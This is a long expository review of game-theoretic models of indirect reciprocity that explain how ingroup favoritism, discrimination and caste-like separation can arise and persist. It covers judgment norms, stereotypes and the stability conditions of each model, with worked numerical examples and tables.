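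Masuda's equation for group labels also gives the tipping point. Closed groups keep a good label part of the time, because outsiders excuse them when the group they refuse is itself bad. If s is the share of groups that are open, an open group earns more per member than a closed one by

(1 − r)(b·s − c) / (2 − s).

This is positive once s exceeds c/b, which is one third here. Favoritism can therefore last even if every group would like to leave it, as long as fewer than a third actually leave.

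Favoritism and full cooperation require different norms, unlike the equilibria of an ordinary coordination problem. Drivers can switch to the other side of the road just by all changing their behavior, but Reds and Blues who change only their behavior are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Each norm combination supports at most one action rule with a positive payoff, so a population with fixed norms can get stuck refusing everybody, but it cannot choose between favoritism and full cooperation. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* reports the same pattern in public goods games, where refusing everybody is stable under any norm and each of the more robust cooperative norms supports only one cooperative strategy.

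If people changed how they judge before they changed how they act, the move to full cooperation would start with a loss. Suppose every group adopts simple standing for all three judgments while its members still refuse all outsiders. Half of the groups now have a good label, and a member who refuses someone from one of these groups loses her own good label. One person in five then has a bad label at any time, and the average payoff drops from 1.2 to 0.96. A lone Red who starts helping outsiders from good groups now earns more, 1.12, because she keeps her good label in her own group. But a group that changes its norm alone never recovers the loss, because the other groups still refuse its members.

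### Avoiding people who deal with outsiders

In Masuda's model, helping a Blue lowers Anna's own payoff, so a small deterrent is enough to stop her. *Spontaneous Discrimination* (Pęski and Szentes, 2013) shows how favoritism can last even when dealing with an outsider brings an immediate gain, among people who neither dislike the other group nor have reason to think its members less able.

In the model, people meet in pairs and are randomly assigned the roles of employer and worker. If the employer hires, the worker earns a fixed wage and the employer earns a profit that varies from match to match but is always positive. Everyone has a fixed physical color, black or white, and a social color that gives a rough record of past dealings. After a hire, the employer's social color may switch to the worker's physical or social color. After a refusal, it may switch back to the employer's own physical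 color. When deciding whether to hire, the employer knows nothing about the worker except these two colors.

Hiring everybody is efficient, and it is always an equilibrium, because if nobody pays attention to color, no one has a reason to start. But suppose that white employers turn away white workers whose social color is black. A white employer who hires a black worker then makes a profit today but risks losing jobs with other whites later. If the profit is small, he refuses. He also refuses white workers who have dealt with black people, because he could take on their social color. Each employer is protecting his own income, but together they boycott white people who deal with black people.

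Pȩski and Szentes derived when such an equilibrium exists. Let μ be a color's share of the population and α the probability that, when a hire changes the employer's social color, it takes the worker's physical rather than social color. If people are very patient, discrimination by members of that color is possible when

average profit < wage × (1 − α) × μ.

With half the population white and α equal to one half, the average profit must be less than a quarter of the wage. The inequality resembles b·r > c, with the share μ in the role of r in Masuda's model, because an employer gives up a profit now to keep a good standing that matters only with future employers of his own color. But in Masuda's model, concern for standing within their own group can make people help outsiders, while here it makes them turn outsiders away.

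The factor 1 − α shows that discrimination depends on second-hand guilt by association. If α is 1, hiring a white worker with a black social color carries no risk, so nobody avoids such workers, and white employers no longer face the threat that made them follow the norm. Second-hand guilt gives employers a personal reason to enforce the norm that Masuda's model lacks, because they would become targets of the boycott if they didn't join it.

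Pȩski and Szentes (2011) illustrated the idea in an earlier version of *Spontaneous Discrimination* with a town where some residents belong to the Ku Klux Klan. Unbiased residents avoid hiring a non-white worker for fear of the Klan, and they also avoid neighbors who have hired one. Once unbiased residents avoid each other in this way, the fear can persist even with no Klan members left. The earlier version also showed that, when small profits are common enough, small disturbances make the color-blind equilibrium unstable. Exactly three stable equilibria remain, and all involve discrimination. Both colors discriminate strongly in one, and only one color does in each of the other two. Small disturbances can therefore move people away from the efficient outcome even after they have reached it.

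One objection is that wages in the model are fixed. Pȩski and Szentes acknowledge that if black workers could accept lower pay, more white employers would hire them. More whites would then have a black social color, and having one would be less of a disadvantage, so discrimination would be harder to sustain. Their preliminary results suggest that the main findings hold as long as wages cannot fall to zero.

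Caste is the closest real case. Pȩski and Szentes compare social color to ritual pollution, under which someone who accepts food from a polluted person becomes polluted too. According to *Those Who Can't Sort, Steal*, Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976) had already analyzed caste as an inefficient equilibrium in which people shun and punish those who break its customs. Such an equilibrium doesn't require a law. *Discrimination as Focal Point* (2017) makes the same point about discrimination against African Americans in the contemporary United States, which rests on social norms, customs and individual beliefs.

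### Would everyone really earn more?

The claim that favoritism leaves everyone worse off depends on Masuda's assumptions. He assumes that all groups are in the same position, that nobody minds another group's gain, and that the helper gives up the same amount and the recipient gains the same amount whether or not they belong to the same group.

Suppose one group has 90 percent of the population and the other has 10 percent. If people meet at random, r is 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. With b = 3 and c = 1, full cooperation gives everyone 2, while perfect favoritism gives majority members 1.8 and minority members 0.2. Everyone gains from full cooperation, but each minority member gains nine times as much as each majority member, so the majority has little reason to press for it.

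The minority may not be able to sustain even favoritism, because its members meet each other so rarely that b·r is 0.3, far below c. Masuda's condition assumes infinitely many groups, so it is only a guide here, but it is consistent with Smit and Santos's finding that a minority cannot sustain help among its own members when the majority refuses to help anyone. Relative group size also affects how strongly people discriminate. In the 2011 version of *Spontaneous Discrimination*, as the white share of the population grows, white employers give up more profit to avoid black workers, and black employers give up less to avoid white workers.

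When favoritism runs in only one direction, full cooperation is no longer better for everyone. Suppose the minority helps everybody and the majority helps only its own members. A member of the majority then earns 2.1, compared with 2 under full cooperation, while a member of the minority loses 0.7. Full cooperation still has the larger total payoff, but moving to it would benefit the minority and leave the majority worse off.

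*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) models two groups whose members may switch to whichever group earns more, so a group's success depends on its lead over the other. Each act of help that the other group does not return takes c from the donor's group and gives b to the other, which shifts the gap in the other group's favor by b + c, or 4 in the running example. Between equal groups, full cooperation and perfect favoritism both leave the gap at zero. People who care only about being ahead therefore have no reason to prefer either outcome, and their worst option is to be the first to help the other group.

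Some people do seem to care about the gap between groups. Pȩski and Szentes recount experiments by the psychologist Henri Tajfel, who assigned teenage boys to arbitrary groups and let them divide money. Most favored their own group, and some widened the difference between the groups even when this left their own group with less.

Milder rivalry can block full cooperation even when people still prefer it. Suppose a Red feels each gain she gives a Blue as a loss to herself, k times as large. At r = 0.6, full cooperation is then worth 2 − 1.2k to her and perfect favoritism 1.2, so she prefers full cooperation when k is below two thirds. But helping a Blue now lowers her payoff by 1 + 3k, and her good label is worth only 1.8, so she stops helping Blues once k exceeds about 0.27. When k is between these two values, everyone would prefer full cooperation but still refuse to help the other group.

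**Different benefits and costs between groups.** Suppose helping an outsider costs C and gives a benefit B, while helping an insider still costs c and gives b. Full cooperation then adds (1 − r)(B − C) to what people earn under favoritism. If language or distance reduces B to 1.5 and raises C to 1.2, the gain at r = 0.6 shrinks from 0.8 to 0.12. If C is larger than B, favoritism is the efficient outcome. The gain can also grow, because outsiders may have what insiders lack. With B = 5 and C = 1 at the same r, people earn 2.8 under full cooperation and 1.2 under favoritism.

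The size of B does not affect Anna's decision, however. Under a lax border norm, she refuses to help a Blue even if B is very large. Under a strict border norm, she helps as long as b·r exceeds C, because her reward comes from other Reds. The Reds could therefore pressure each other into giving help that costs them more than it benefits the Blues. This is ruled out only if whole groups would close themselves off, since a group does better when it stops exchanging such help.

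Masuda also assumes that help within the group is worth the same whether the group is open or closed. Choy (2013), in *A Theory of Cooperation through Social Division, with Evidence from Nepal*, dropped that assumption and reached the opposite conclusion about welfare in some cases. People in Choy's model search for long-term partners, and each partner is tempted to cheat. A ban on dealing with other groups makes a new partner harder to find, so people have more to lose by cheating and partners can sustain more cooperation. If long-term cooperation matters enough, everyone may be better off in a divided society. In the running example with r = 0.6, closing the group would have to raise the net benefit of each act of help within it from 2 to more than 3.33 to make up for the lost help from outsiders.

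People obey the ban in Choy's model because a partner can see which groups they have dealt with before. Partners expect someone who has dealt with a lower-ranking group to keep searching widely, and so to be less committed. As in *Spontaneous Discrimination*, a record of contacts is enough to enforce separation among people with no prejudice.

Choy tested the idea on informal loans between villagers in Nepal, which take place mostly within castes. The theory implies less lending inside castes that make up a larger share of their ward, because their members can replace a partner more easily, and the data fit this. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show that caste barriers make villagers better off. In Choy's model, separation also causes losses. It keeps groups with different resources from trading, and it lowers the return to education, because educated people have fewer partners with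 whom to use what they know and because education makes it harder for them to commit to their own group.

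## Can ingroup favoritism arise when everyone applies one standard to all?

In Masuda's model, favoritism disappears once observers judge every act by the same norm. That result assumes all outsiders share one opinion of a group. Nakamura and Masuda dropped this assumption but kept the single norm. Donors in their model ignore group membership, yet they end up helping their own group more than others.

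### Groups that do not compare notes

The population is infinitely large and consists of M groups of equal size. Each group has its own observer, who labels every person in the population. All observers apply the same norm to the same acts, but each assigns the wrong label with a small probability μ. Every donor is a discriminator, who decides whether to help based on the label that the donor's own group's observer gave the recipient.

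One wrong label can make two groups disagree about several people. Suppose the groups are Reds, Blues and Greens, every group labels everyone good, and observers use stern judging. Ben, a Blue, helps somebody, but the Red observer mistakenly labels him bad. Anna, a Red, then meets Ben and refuses to help him. The Reds approve, because they consider Ben bad. The Blues and the Greens consider him good, so they label Anna bad. Next David, a Blue, meets Anna and refuses to help her. The Blues approve, but the Reds still consider Anna good, so they label David bad.

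Meanwhile, Ben can regain his good label among the Reds by helping someone whom all three groups consider good. That corrects the mistake about him, but the Reds and the Blues still disagree about Anna and David, who both did what their own groups consider right.

Helping can also spread disagreement. If Eva, a Green, helps Ben while the Reds consider him bad, the Reds label her bad under stern judging. Under simple standing they would label her good. The two norms differ only in how people label someone who helps a person they consider bad.

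| Donor's group sees the recipient as | Observer's group sees him as | Donor's act | Verdict under stern judging | Verdict under simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | helps | good | good |
| good | bad | helps | bad | good |
| bad | good | refuses | bad | bad |
| bad | bad | refuses | good | good |

Observers from the donor's own group always see the recipient as she does, so they encounter only the cases in the first and last rows and approve of whatever a discriminator does. A person therefore has a bad label in her own group only when that group's observer makes a mistake, so a share 1 − μ of insiders have a good label under both norms. Observers from other groups can encounter the cases in any of the four rows, and only outsiders receive unjust verdicts.

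### Why half of all outsiders get a bad label

Let p be the share of outsiders whom a group considers good. Under stern judging, a Red observer labels a Blue donor good if the Reds and the Blues have the same opinion of the recipient. If mistakes are so rare that nearly all insiders have a good label, the chance that the two groups agree depends on who the recipient is.

- If the recipient is a Blue, the Blues consider him good and the Reds do so with probability p, so the two groups agree with probability p.
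- If the recipient is a Red, the Reds consider him good and the Blues do so with probability p, so they again agree with probability p.
- If the recipient is a Green, both groups consider him good with probability p² and both consider him bad with probability (1 − p)².

With many groups, a Blue donor hardly ever meets a Red in particular. She meets another Blue with probability r and someone from a third group with probability 1 − r, so in the long run

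p = r·p + (1 − r)·[p² + (1 − p)²].

Subtracting r·p from both sides and dividing by 1 − r gives p = 2p² − 2p + 1, or

2p² − 3p + 1 = 0.

This factors into (2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so p is either 1 or 1/2. The within-group share drops out, as it did in Masuda's equation for group labels.

The solution p = 1 is unstable. If the Reds and the Blues each consider 99 percent of outsiders good, they agree about a Green with probability 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98 percent, because either group may hold the bad opinion. At r = 0.6, the share of outsiders with a good label falls from 99 to 98.6 percent after one round of new labels and keeps falling. The solution p = 1/2 is stable, since the share moves from 60 percent to 57 and from 40 percent to 45. If observers make mistakes, p = 1 is no longer a solution, and one half is the only outcome. The same holds when there are only two groups.

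These equations treat two groups' opinions of someone in a third group as independent, so they exaggerate how fast agreement breaks down. *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* (Oishi, Shimada and Ito, 2012) showed that under stern judging, two observers of the same act agree about the donor exactly when they agree about the recipient. A disagreement about a recipient therefore passes to the donor, and on average disagreements neither multiply nor die out. New mistakes add disagreements, and no act that people can perform reduces the total.

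If everyone starts with a good label and observers err 1 percent of the time, this slower process leaves about 84 percent of outsiders with a good label after ten rounds of new labels and about 57 percent after fifty. The share still eventually falls to one half. Nakamura and Masuda's simulations of 1,000 people gave results close to those from their formulas.

Discriminators thus help insiders almost always and outsiders half of the time. At r = 0.6 they help in 80 percent of encounters, and with b = 3 and c = 1 they earn 1.6. Both figures match partial favoritism in Masuda's model, but there the cause was that half of the groups had a bad reputation with all outsiders. Here, every group considers its own members good and half of the outsiders bad, and which half differs from group to group. Kessinger and colleagues found a similar gap with two equal groups that mix at random and a 2 percent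 rate of mistakes in both acting and judging. Each group considers 97 percent of its own members good but only 47 percent of the other group.

Nakamura and Masuda note that this mechanism differs from the favoritism psychologists observe in experiments, where people respond to a sign of the other person's group. If asked for their reasons, these donors would cite only the conduct of individuals. To reduce the favoritism, donors would have to learn how other groups see the recipient. Changing their attitudes toward the other group would not help, since they have none.

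### Simple standing and degrees of sternness

Under simple standing, every observer approves of every act of help, including help for someone the observer considers bad. So each time a donor helps, all groups again agree that she is good, unless new mistakes occur. Since donors nearly always help, disagreements disappear almost as fast as they arise.

Let δ be the share of outsiders whom a group considers bad. An outside observer labels a donor bad by mistake, with probability μ, or because she refuses someone the observer considers good. She refuses a fellow member with probability μ and an outsider with probability δ. When mistakes are rare, this gives

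δ = μ + r·μ + (1 − r)·δ,

so δ = μ(1 + r)/r. Subtracting the share μ of insiders who also have a bad label leaves a bias of μ/r. At r = 0.6 and an error rate of 1 percent, donors help insiders about 1.7 percentage points more often than outsiders. The bias grows if people rarely meet their own group, but it shrinks to nothing as observers become more accurate. Under stern judging, greater accuracy only delays the slide to one half.

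Nakamura and Masuda also studied a mixed rule, under which observers use stern judging with probability α and simple standing otherwise. The bias rises with α. Solving their equations for many groups, with r = 0.6 and an error rate of 1 percent, gives these values:

| Probability of stern judging (α) | Outsiders helped | Gap between insiders and outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 91% | 8 points |
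| 0.8 | 69% | 30 points |
| 1 | 50% | 49 points |

Most of the bias appears only when observers nearly always condemn those who help a bad recipient. This does no harm in a single population, where everyone agrees on who is bad. But when two groups disagree about a recipient, the group that considers him bad also labels anyone who helps him bad.

### Who can invade

These populations last if rare newcomers who help everybody, or who refuse everybody, cannot earn more than discriminators. Nakamura and Masuda derived the ranges of b/c in which this holds.

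| | Simple standing | Stern judging, many groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stable when | 1 < b/c < 1/(1 − r) | b/c > 1/r |
| At r = 0.6 | between 1 and 2.5 | above 1.67 |
| Who invades below the range | people who refuse everybody | people who refuse everybody |
| Who invades above the range | people who help everybody | nobody |

Under stern judging with many groups, a lone refuser's own group labels her good only when she refuses someone it considers bad. At r = 0.6 this happens in 20 percent of her turns as donor, because two in five recipients are outsiders and half of those have a bad label. Other groups consider her good half of the time, as they do everyone else. With b = 3 and c = 1 she earns 3 × (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.96, compared with 1.6 for a discriminator. A discriminator earns more than a refuser exactly when r times b exceeds c, which is also the condition in Masuda's model. Someone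 who helps everybody also earns less than a discriminator, at 1.04, because her own group labels her bad whenever she helps someone it considers bad.

Under simple standing, refusers earn almost nothing, but people who help everybody earn slightly more than discriminators. Everyone approves of their help, whereas a discriminator who refuses someone mistakenly labeled bad loses her good label in other groups. This loss matters more when she meets outsiders more often, which is why the upper limit depends on 1 − r. At b = 3, c = 1 and an error rate of 1 percent, helping everybody earns about 0.003 more per round than discriminating. Simple standing is therefore unstable in this example, although it nearly eliminates favoritism and people earn about 1.97 under it, compared with 1.6 under stern judging, which is stable and produces strong favoritism.

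The upper limit for simple standing is the least secure of these results. It comes from comparing a gain and a loss that are both about the size of the error rate, so small inaccuracies matter. When a Blue unjustly refuses to help someone, the Reds and the Greens usually both condemn him, so if a Red later refuses to help him, the Greens excuse her. The independence assumption leaves out this overlap and so overstates how often discriminators lose their good label. The true limit is probably above 2.5.

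As r falls to zero and the number of groups grows without limit, each person in effect judges alone, and Nakamura and Masuda's ranges become empty under both norms. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) confirms that stern judging fails when every opinion is private, with its followers considering only half of each other good. But it finds that simple standing stays evolutionarily stable, because its followers still consider each other good and can tell one another apart from people who are always bad.

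Cooperation is also harder to sustain with more groups. If people in M groups mix at random, r equals 1/M, and Nakamura and Masuda's condition for stern judging simplifies to b/c > (M + 1)/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, four groups can sustain cooperation, but five cannot. Even when this condition holds, outsiders get help only half of the time. Meeting one's own group more often makes cooperation easier to sustain but does not change how strongly donors favor insiders.

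### Opinions that create the groups

Nakamura and Masuda take the groups as given, while Oishi and colleagues start with a population that has none. Each person forms a private opinion of everyone else, sees every act without error, and initially considers each other person good with probability t. Oishi and colleagues work out the outcome under each of the 16 second-order norms when everyone is a discriminator. Only stern judging splits the population into exclusive groups, whose members help each other and nobody else.

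Two people who start with the same opinion of one person can come to agree about someone who deals with him, and then about further people. Eventually the population splits into two blocs, with shares t and 1 − t, that hold opposite opinions of everybody. Each bloc always approves of what its own discriminators do, so it considers its own members good and everyone in the other bloc bad. Under 12 of the 16 norms, including simple standing, all observers judge at least one act the same way, whatever they think of the recipient. Such acts gradually bring everyone to the same opinions, so no blocs form.

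Favoritism is perfect here, whereas outsiders in Nakamura and Masuda's model get help half of the time. Their model has continual mistakes, which keep changing whom each group dislikes. Here there are no mistakes, so opinions stay fixed once the blocs have formed.

Two blocs are stable against refusers only if they differ enough in size, because a refuser always pleases somebody. When she refuses a member of one bloc, the other bloc considers her good. With t = 0.75, discriminators receive help in 62.5 percent of encounters on average and refusers in 37.5 percent, so b/c must exceed 2.5. In general the condition is

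b/c > ½·[1/(2t − 1)² + 1].

The threshold rises without limit as t approaches one half. With b = 3 and c = 1, the larger bloc must contain more than about 72 percent of the population. A society that divides evenly over whom to trust therefore can't sustain help even within each half, because someone who refuses to help receives as much help as anyone else.

### Replacing individual records with stereotypes

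If disagreement about individuals causes favoritism, people might do better to judge by something easier to agree on, such as a shared opinion of each group. Kawakatsu and colleagues tested this with two equal groups whose members mix at random and use stern judging. Individual records and stereotypes can each be public, shared only within a group, or private to each person, which gives nine combinations.

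In a population of discriminators, cooperation is highest when everybody relies on whichever kind of information is shared more widely. If opinions of individuals are private but the whole population has one opinion of each group, people cooperate most when they use only stereotypes. If opinions of individuals are public and stereotypes are not, they cooperate most when they use only opinions of individuals. When both are public, or both are shared within groups, relying entirely on either works equally well and mixing them is worse. When both are private, it makes no difference which one people use.

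A stereotype is an imprecise guide to Ben because it may be based on what another Blue did. But stern judging penalizes disagreement, and people who use the same stereotype rarely disagree. They consider each other's refusals justified, so few people lose a good label unfairly. Stereotypes also require only one judgment per group instead of one per person, so observers have fewer chances to make a mistake.

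Favoritism appears in this model only when information circulates within groups, and stern judging again produces a much larger gap between help for insiders and help for outsiders than the other three norms do. When information is fully public or fully private, donors help both equally. This supports Nakamura and Masuda's explanation, because Kawakatsu and colleagues also gave donors no rule that mentions their own group. Favoritism can therefore arise as easily when the Reds share one stereotype and the Blues share another as when each group keeps its own records of individuals. In some of the nine combinations, the amount of stereotyping that yields the most help overall also gives insiders the largest advantage.

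Wei and colleagues model stereotypes about ways of behaving in a single mixed population with public reputations. They find that stereotyping increases the number of stable norms and action rules, but this doesn't show whether it would reduce favoritism between social groups.

### When stereotypes do harm

The comparison of the nine combinations assumes that everybody stereotypes to the same degree. If people can choose, they may not settle on what is best for the population. Kawakatsu and colleagues let stereotyping compete with consulting individual records, with b = 3, c = 1, public stereotypes and a fee of 0.3 for consulting a record. Everybody would earn most if all donors used stereotypes and avoided the fee, but donors drift toward individual records. This happens because a donor who consults records refuses the right people, which protects her own label, and other donors read that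 label.

Errors in the other direction are harder to undo, because people can keep using group labels after the high fees that led them to do so have fallen. When nearly everyone uses group labels, a person who starts checking individual records pays the fee but gains little, because hardly anyone checks hers. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that the outcome depended on the starting point in this way whenever individual records were public or shared within groups.

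Lowering the fee for consulting individual records raises cooperation if records circulate more widely than stereotypes, but reduces it if stereotypes circulate more widely, because people then stop using the information they agree on. If both circulate equally widely, the fee has little effect on how much people help.

Stereotypes do the most damage when some people ignore reputations. Kawakatsu and colleagues call stereotyping a Trojan horse because people who stereotype can open the way for people who refuse to cooperate with anyone. They found similar results whether information is public or circulates within groups.

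Favoritism can also arise. In a further analysis, Kawakatsu and colleagues added people who always help their own group and never help the other. With public information, discriminators who use individual records can keep these people from spreading if consulting the records reduces payoffs only slightly. If it reduces payoffs a lot, people who help only their own group can displace both the discriminators who use records and those who use stereotypes, and a population that helps only insiders is the only stable outcome. Shared stereotypes that favor neither group can therefore lead to a population that explicitly discriminates by group membership.

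Kawakatsu and colleagues suggest that the hostile stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans in the United States may have similar effects. The parallel is loose because people in their model meet both groups equally often and stereotype each to the same degree. Partisans mostly meet their own side and know its members as individuals. The same is true of people in Masuda's model, where group labels for outsiders did not undermine cooperation.

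### Pessimism about outsiders

All these models involve third parties who judge. Stereotypes can also come from personal experience, when someone helps or refuses the next Blue according to how Blues have treated her before. *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (Stewart and Raihani, 2023) studies this process, which it calls group reciprocity. Unlike indirect reciprocity, it depends on how a group's members have treated the person deciding, rather than on how they have treated others.

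If k of the n members of a group helped Anna in the last round, she helps the next member she meets with a probability that changes linearly with k/n. People copy the strategies of others who earn more, and the population moves back and forth between cooperative and uncooperative strategies. Stewart and Raihani measure warmth, which is positive if people help members of the group more often than not. They also measure judgment bias, which is negative if people tend to give less help than they received. They call negative bias pessimism, although it is a property of the strategy and not a belief that anyone in the model holds.

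Positive stereotypes are hard to maintain toward large groups. In their simulations with ten groups, stereotypes stay positive up to about 50 members per group if the benefit of help is 20 times its cost, but only up to about 10 if it is 5 times the cost, counting only the members a given person deals with. When one member of a large group refuses to help, everyone else becomes slightly less willing to help anyone in that group, so the whole group shares the loss and the refuser bears only a small part of it. Group labels are fragile for the same reason in the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues.

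Strategies become pessimistic before help declines. By Stewart and Raihani's approximations for a benefit of 5 times the cost, people can on average help a group's members in as many as nine encounters out of ten and still follow strategies that are pessimistic on average. To someone who watched only their behavior, the two groups would seem to be on good terms. But the cooperation is vulnerable, because people following these strategies respond to a few refusals with more refusals than they received.

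Stewart and Raihani show this vulnerability by halving the benefit of help, from 5 to 2.5 times its cost, as an economic crisis might. People still divide others into the categories that suited the earlier conditions, and at intermediate costs of remembering individuals, this mismatch turns positive stereotypes negative. The harm could pass if people redrew the categories, for example by lumping fewer people together, but this is difficult because many people would have to change how they classify others. Stewart and Raihani therefore recommend encouraging people to adapt their stereotypes, and think discouraging stereotyping altogether may be unnecessary.

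One of Stewart and Raihani's variations seems to contradict Kawakatsu and colleagues. Stereotypes became colder when people could respond to the whole population's average experience of a group instead of their own, whereas Kawakatsu and colleagues found that sharing stereotypes more widely can increase help. Shared information plays a different role in the two models. In group reciprocity, Anna's treatment of a Blue affects how that Blue will treat people like her, and pooling everyone's experience probably weakens this link. In indirect reciprocity, donors depend on observers judging them by the same labels, which is more likely when a stereotype is shared more widely.

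## Can both outcomes be stable in the same population?

Full cooperation and ingroup favoritism can both be stable at the same values of b, c and r if groups can have their own ways of judging. They cannot both be stable if everybody keeps judging in the same way and only conduct can change.

### With fixed norms, the only rival is general refusal

Masuda's search found that each combination of norms supports at most one stable action rule with a positive payoff. The border norm, by which the Reds judge how a Red treats outsiders, explains why. Anna's treatment of a Blue can change her personal label, which is worth b·r, but not how other groups treat her. So if b·r exceeds c, her best choice is to help when the Reds would label her good for helping and bad for refusing, and to refuse otherwise.

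The border norm therefore determines her best action toward good groups and toward bad groups, regardless of how other groups behave. If the norm rewards help only for good groups, she does best as a discriminator, helping outsiders from good groups and refusing those from bad ones. If it never rewards help, she does best to refuse all outsiders. The two strategies cannot both be best under the same border norm.

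This rule reproduces Masuda's count of 588 stable pairs. Three home norms make people discriminate inside the group, 13 border norms remain once mirror images are left out, and there are 16 outside norms, for 624 combinations. Of these, 36 are not stable because the home norm is shunning and the border norm condemns what members do, so nobody keeps a good label and nobody gets help.

Some of the excluded populations are only slightly unstable. Suppose the border norm is simple standing, outsiders use image scoring, and everyone refuses outsiders. Nearly all groups are then labeled bad, and a Red can gain from helping outsiders only when she meets one of the few groups mistakenly labeled good. With b = 3, c = 1, r = 0.6 and a 1 percent error rate, helping those groups earns her about 0.003 more per round. Favoritism isn't stable here, but it could take a long time to disappear.

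General refusal is stable under every norm, so it rivals both full cooperation and favoritism. A good label is valuable only if fellow members act on it. If a share f of the Reds are discriminators and the rest refuse everyone, the label is worth b·r·f, and helping is worthwhile only if f exceeds c/(b·r). This threshold is 56 percent at r = 0.6 and 37 percent at r = 0.9, compared with one third in an undivided population. Only the share in a player's own group matters, so one group can fall into general refusal while the others keep cooperating.

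### Changing how people judge

This is why Masuda considers it futile to urge people to help outsiders while the norms stay the same. If the Reds don't care how their members treat outsiders, the temptation to refuse help does not shrink as more people are persuaded to give it.

A campaign to change how people judge one another can become self-sustaining. Suppose that when a Red refuses to help a good group, the other Reds condemn her with probability q and otherwise overlook it. By refusing, she saves 1 but loses a label worth 1.8 with probability q, so she helps out of self-interest once q exceeds c/(b·r), or 56 percent.

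Outsiders must judge strictly as well. Otherwise closed groups would prosper or, under image scoring or shunning, the reform would stop at partial favoritism.

### Groups that bring their own norms

Masuda's second test considers whole groups that arrive from elsewhere and may have different norms. A group can come from any population that resists single newcomers, including those in which nobody helps. It keeps its own conduct and way of judging its members, while the residents judge it by their outside norm. Residents pass if no arriving group can earn more than they do. If an arriving group earns the same, the residents must also earn more than the newcomers in a population made up of newcomers.

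Apart from ties with close variants of themselves, 140 pairs pass. Sorting them by outside norm shows where the outcomes overlap:

| Outside norm | Full cooperation | Partial favoritism | Perfect favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Stern judging | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Shunning | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Each of the other thirteen | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| All sixteen together | 8 | 4 | 128 |

If outsiders use simple standing or stern judging, full cooperation and perfect favoritism are both stable against arriving groups at the same values of b, c and r. The two outcomes differ in whether groups condemn their own members for refusing to help outsiders with good reputations.

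The variants that have equal payoffs differ only in the home and border norms. Under full cooperation, groups can use simple standing or stern judging for each of these norms, which gives four variants. They lead to different judgments only when a member helps someone with a bad label, which hardly ever happens. Groups with different variants can therefore coexist, and a population can drift from one variant to another without any change in payoffs.

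Drift may matter more under perfect favoritism, where each outside norm allows eight variants. Under some variants the Reds approve of a member who helps a Blue, and under others they condemn her. This difference doesn't affect behavior while no Red helps Blues. But the first Red to help every outsider would earn 0.8 if the Reds approved and 0.08 if they condemned her, so drift can make a closed population harder to reform without any visible sign.

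The count of 128 pairs treats each of the sixteen outside norms as a separate case, although people behave identically in all of them, so it doesn't show that favoritism is sixteen times as likely as full cooperation. The counts also depend on the model's details. When Masuda let outsiders update a group's label after two of its members interact, the totals became 16 for full cooperation, none for partial favoritism and 128 for perfect favoritism. The four cases of partial favoritism turned into full cooperation because a group that had lost its good label could now regain it when its members helped one another.

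Masuda deliberately did not model how norms spread. Modeling reproduction would have complicated the analysis and might have made the mechanism look like group selection, in which successful groups replace unsuccessful ones.

### Simple standing against stern judging

When each group keeps its own records and all use the same norm, simple standing yields nearly full cooperation and stern judging yields strong favoritism. Nakamura and Masuda also simulated populations in which some groups used simple standing and the rest used stern judging, with r = 0.6, c = 1 and every player a discriminator. They compared the groups' payoffs to infer which norm would spread if groups adopted the more successful one.

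| Benefit b | With 8 groups | With 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stern judging takes over | Stern judging takes over |
| 4 | Stern judging takes over, or a few stern groups persist among groups using simple standing | Either norm can take over |
| 6 | Either norm can take over | Either norm can take over |

Where either norm can take over, the outcome depends on how many groups start with stern judging, and simple standing wins from more starting points as b rises. Kessinger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let norms compete. Stern judging could usually spread when less than half of the population started with it, and its advantage was largest when b was small.

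A rough calculation for many groups and rare mistakes shows why b matters. Suppose one group uses stern judging and all others use simple standing. The others help almost everybody, including people the stern group considers bad, and the stern group then considers the helpers bad too. Donors therefore get the same label as their recipients in the stern group's records, so half of all outsiders end up labeled bad.

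At r = 0.6, members of the stern group therefore refuse to help in 20 percent of their turns as donor, which raises their payoff by 0.2c. Other groups consider these refusals unjust, so the members have a bad label there 20 percent of the time. Since 40 percent of their potential helpers are outsiders, they lose help in 8 percent of their turns as recipient, which lowers their payoff by 0.08b. The stern group has a higher payoff than the others if b/c is below 2.5, or in general below 1/(1 − r).

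In the opposite case, a lone group with simple standing among groups that use stern judging earns less than its neighbors for any value of b. Its members get help in 80 percent of their turns as recipient, like everybody else, but they give help in 93 percent of their turns as donor because they consider only about one outsider in six bad. Stern judging is therefore secure once most groups use it.

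In the running example, b/c is 3, so with many groups either norm can last. With only eight groups, one stern group is a noticeable part of the population, and its refusals lower the payoffs of the groups it competes with. By the same reasoning, the two kinds of group then earn almost the same at b = 4, which is probably why the number of groups matters there.

Nakamura and Masuda's formulas also give 1/(1 − r) as the value of b/c above which people who help everybody can invade simple standing. If both limits were exact, one invader or the other could always invade simple standing. But the limit for people who help everybody is probably higher, and their advantage in the running example is tiny compared with the disadvantage of a lone stern group, which earns 0.04 less per round than its neighbors.

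### When the two norms stop disagreeing

Uchida and Sigmund (2010) showed in *The competition of assessment rules for indirect reciprocity* that the two norms can also coexist. They studied one large population whose members meet at random. Some people help everybody, some refuse everybody, and the rest help those they consider good, judging by image scoring, simple standing or stern judging. Strategies that earn more become more common.

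People who help everybody also help those with a bad label, and simple standing and stern judging disagree about whether doing so is good. As long as some people help everybody, followers of stern judging are therefore less likely to help followers of simple standing than the other way around. If the two groups are equally common, followers of stern judging earn more.

This advantage is temporary. People who help everybody have the same reputation as followers of simple standing among those followers, but a worse one among followers of stern judging. They also give up more payoff by helping, so they earn less and die out. The two norms differ only on whether it is good to help a person with a bad label, and nobody does that anymore. Followers of both norms therefore agree on everybody's label and earn the same payoff, so any mixture of them can persist.

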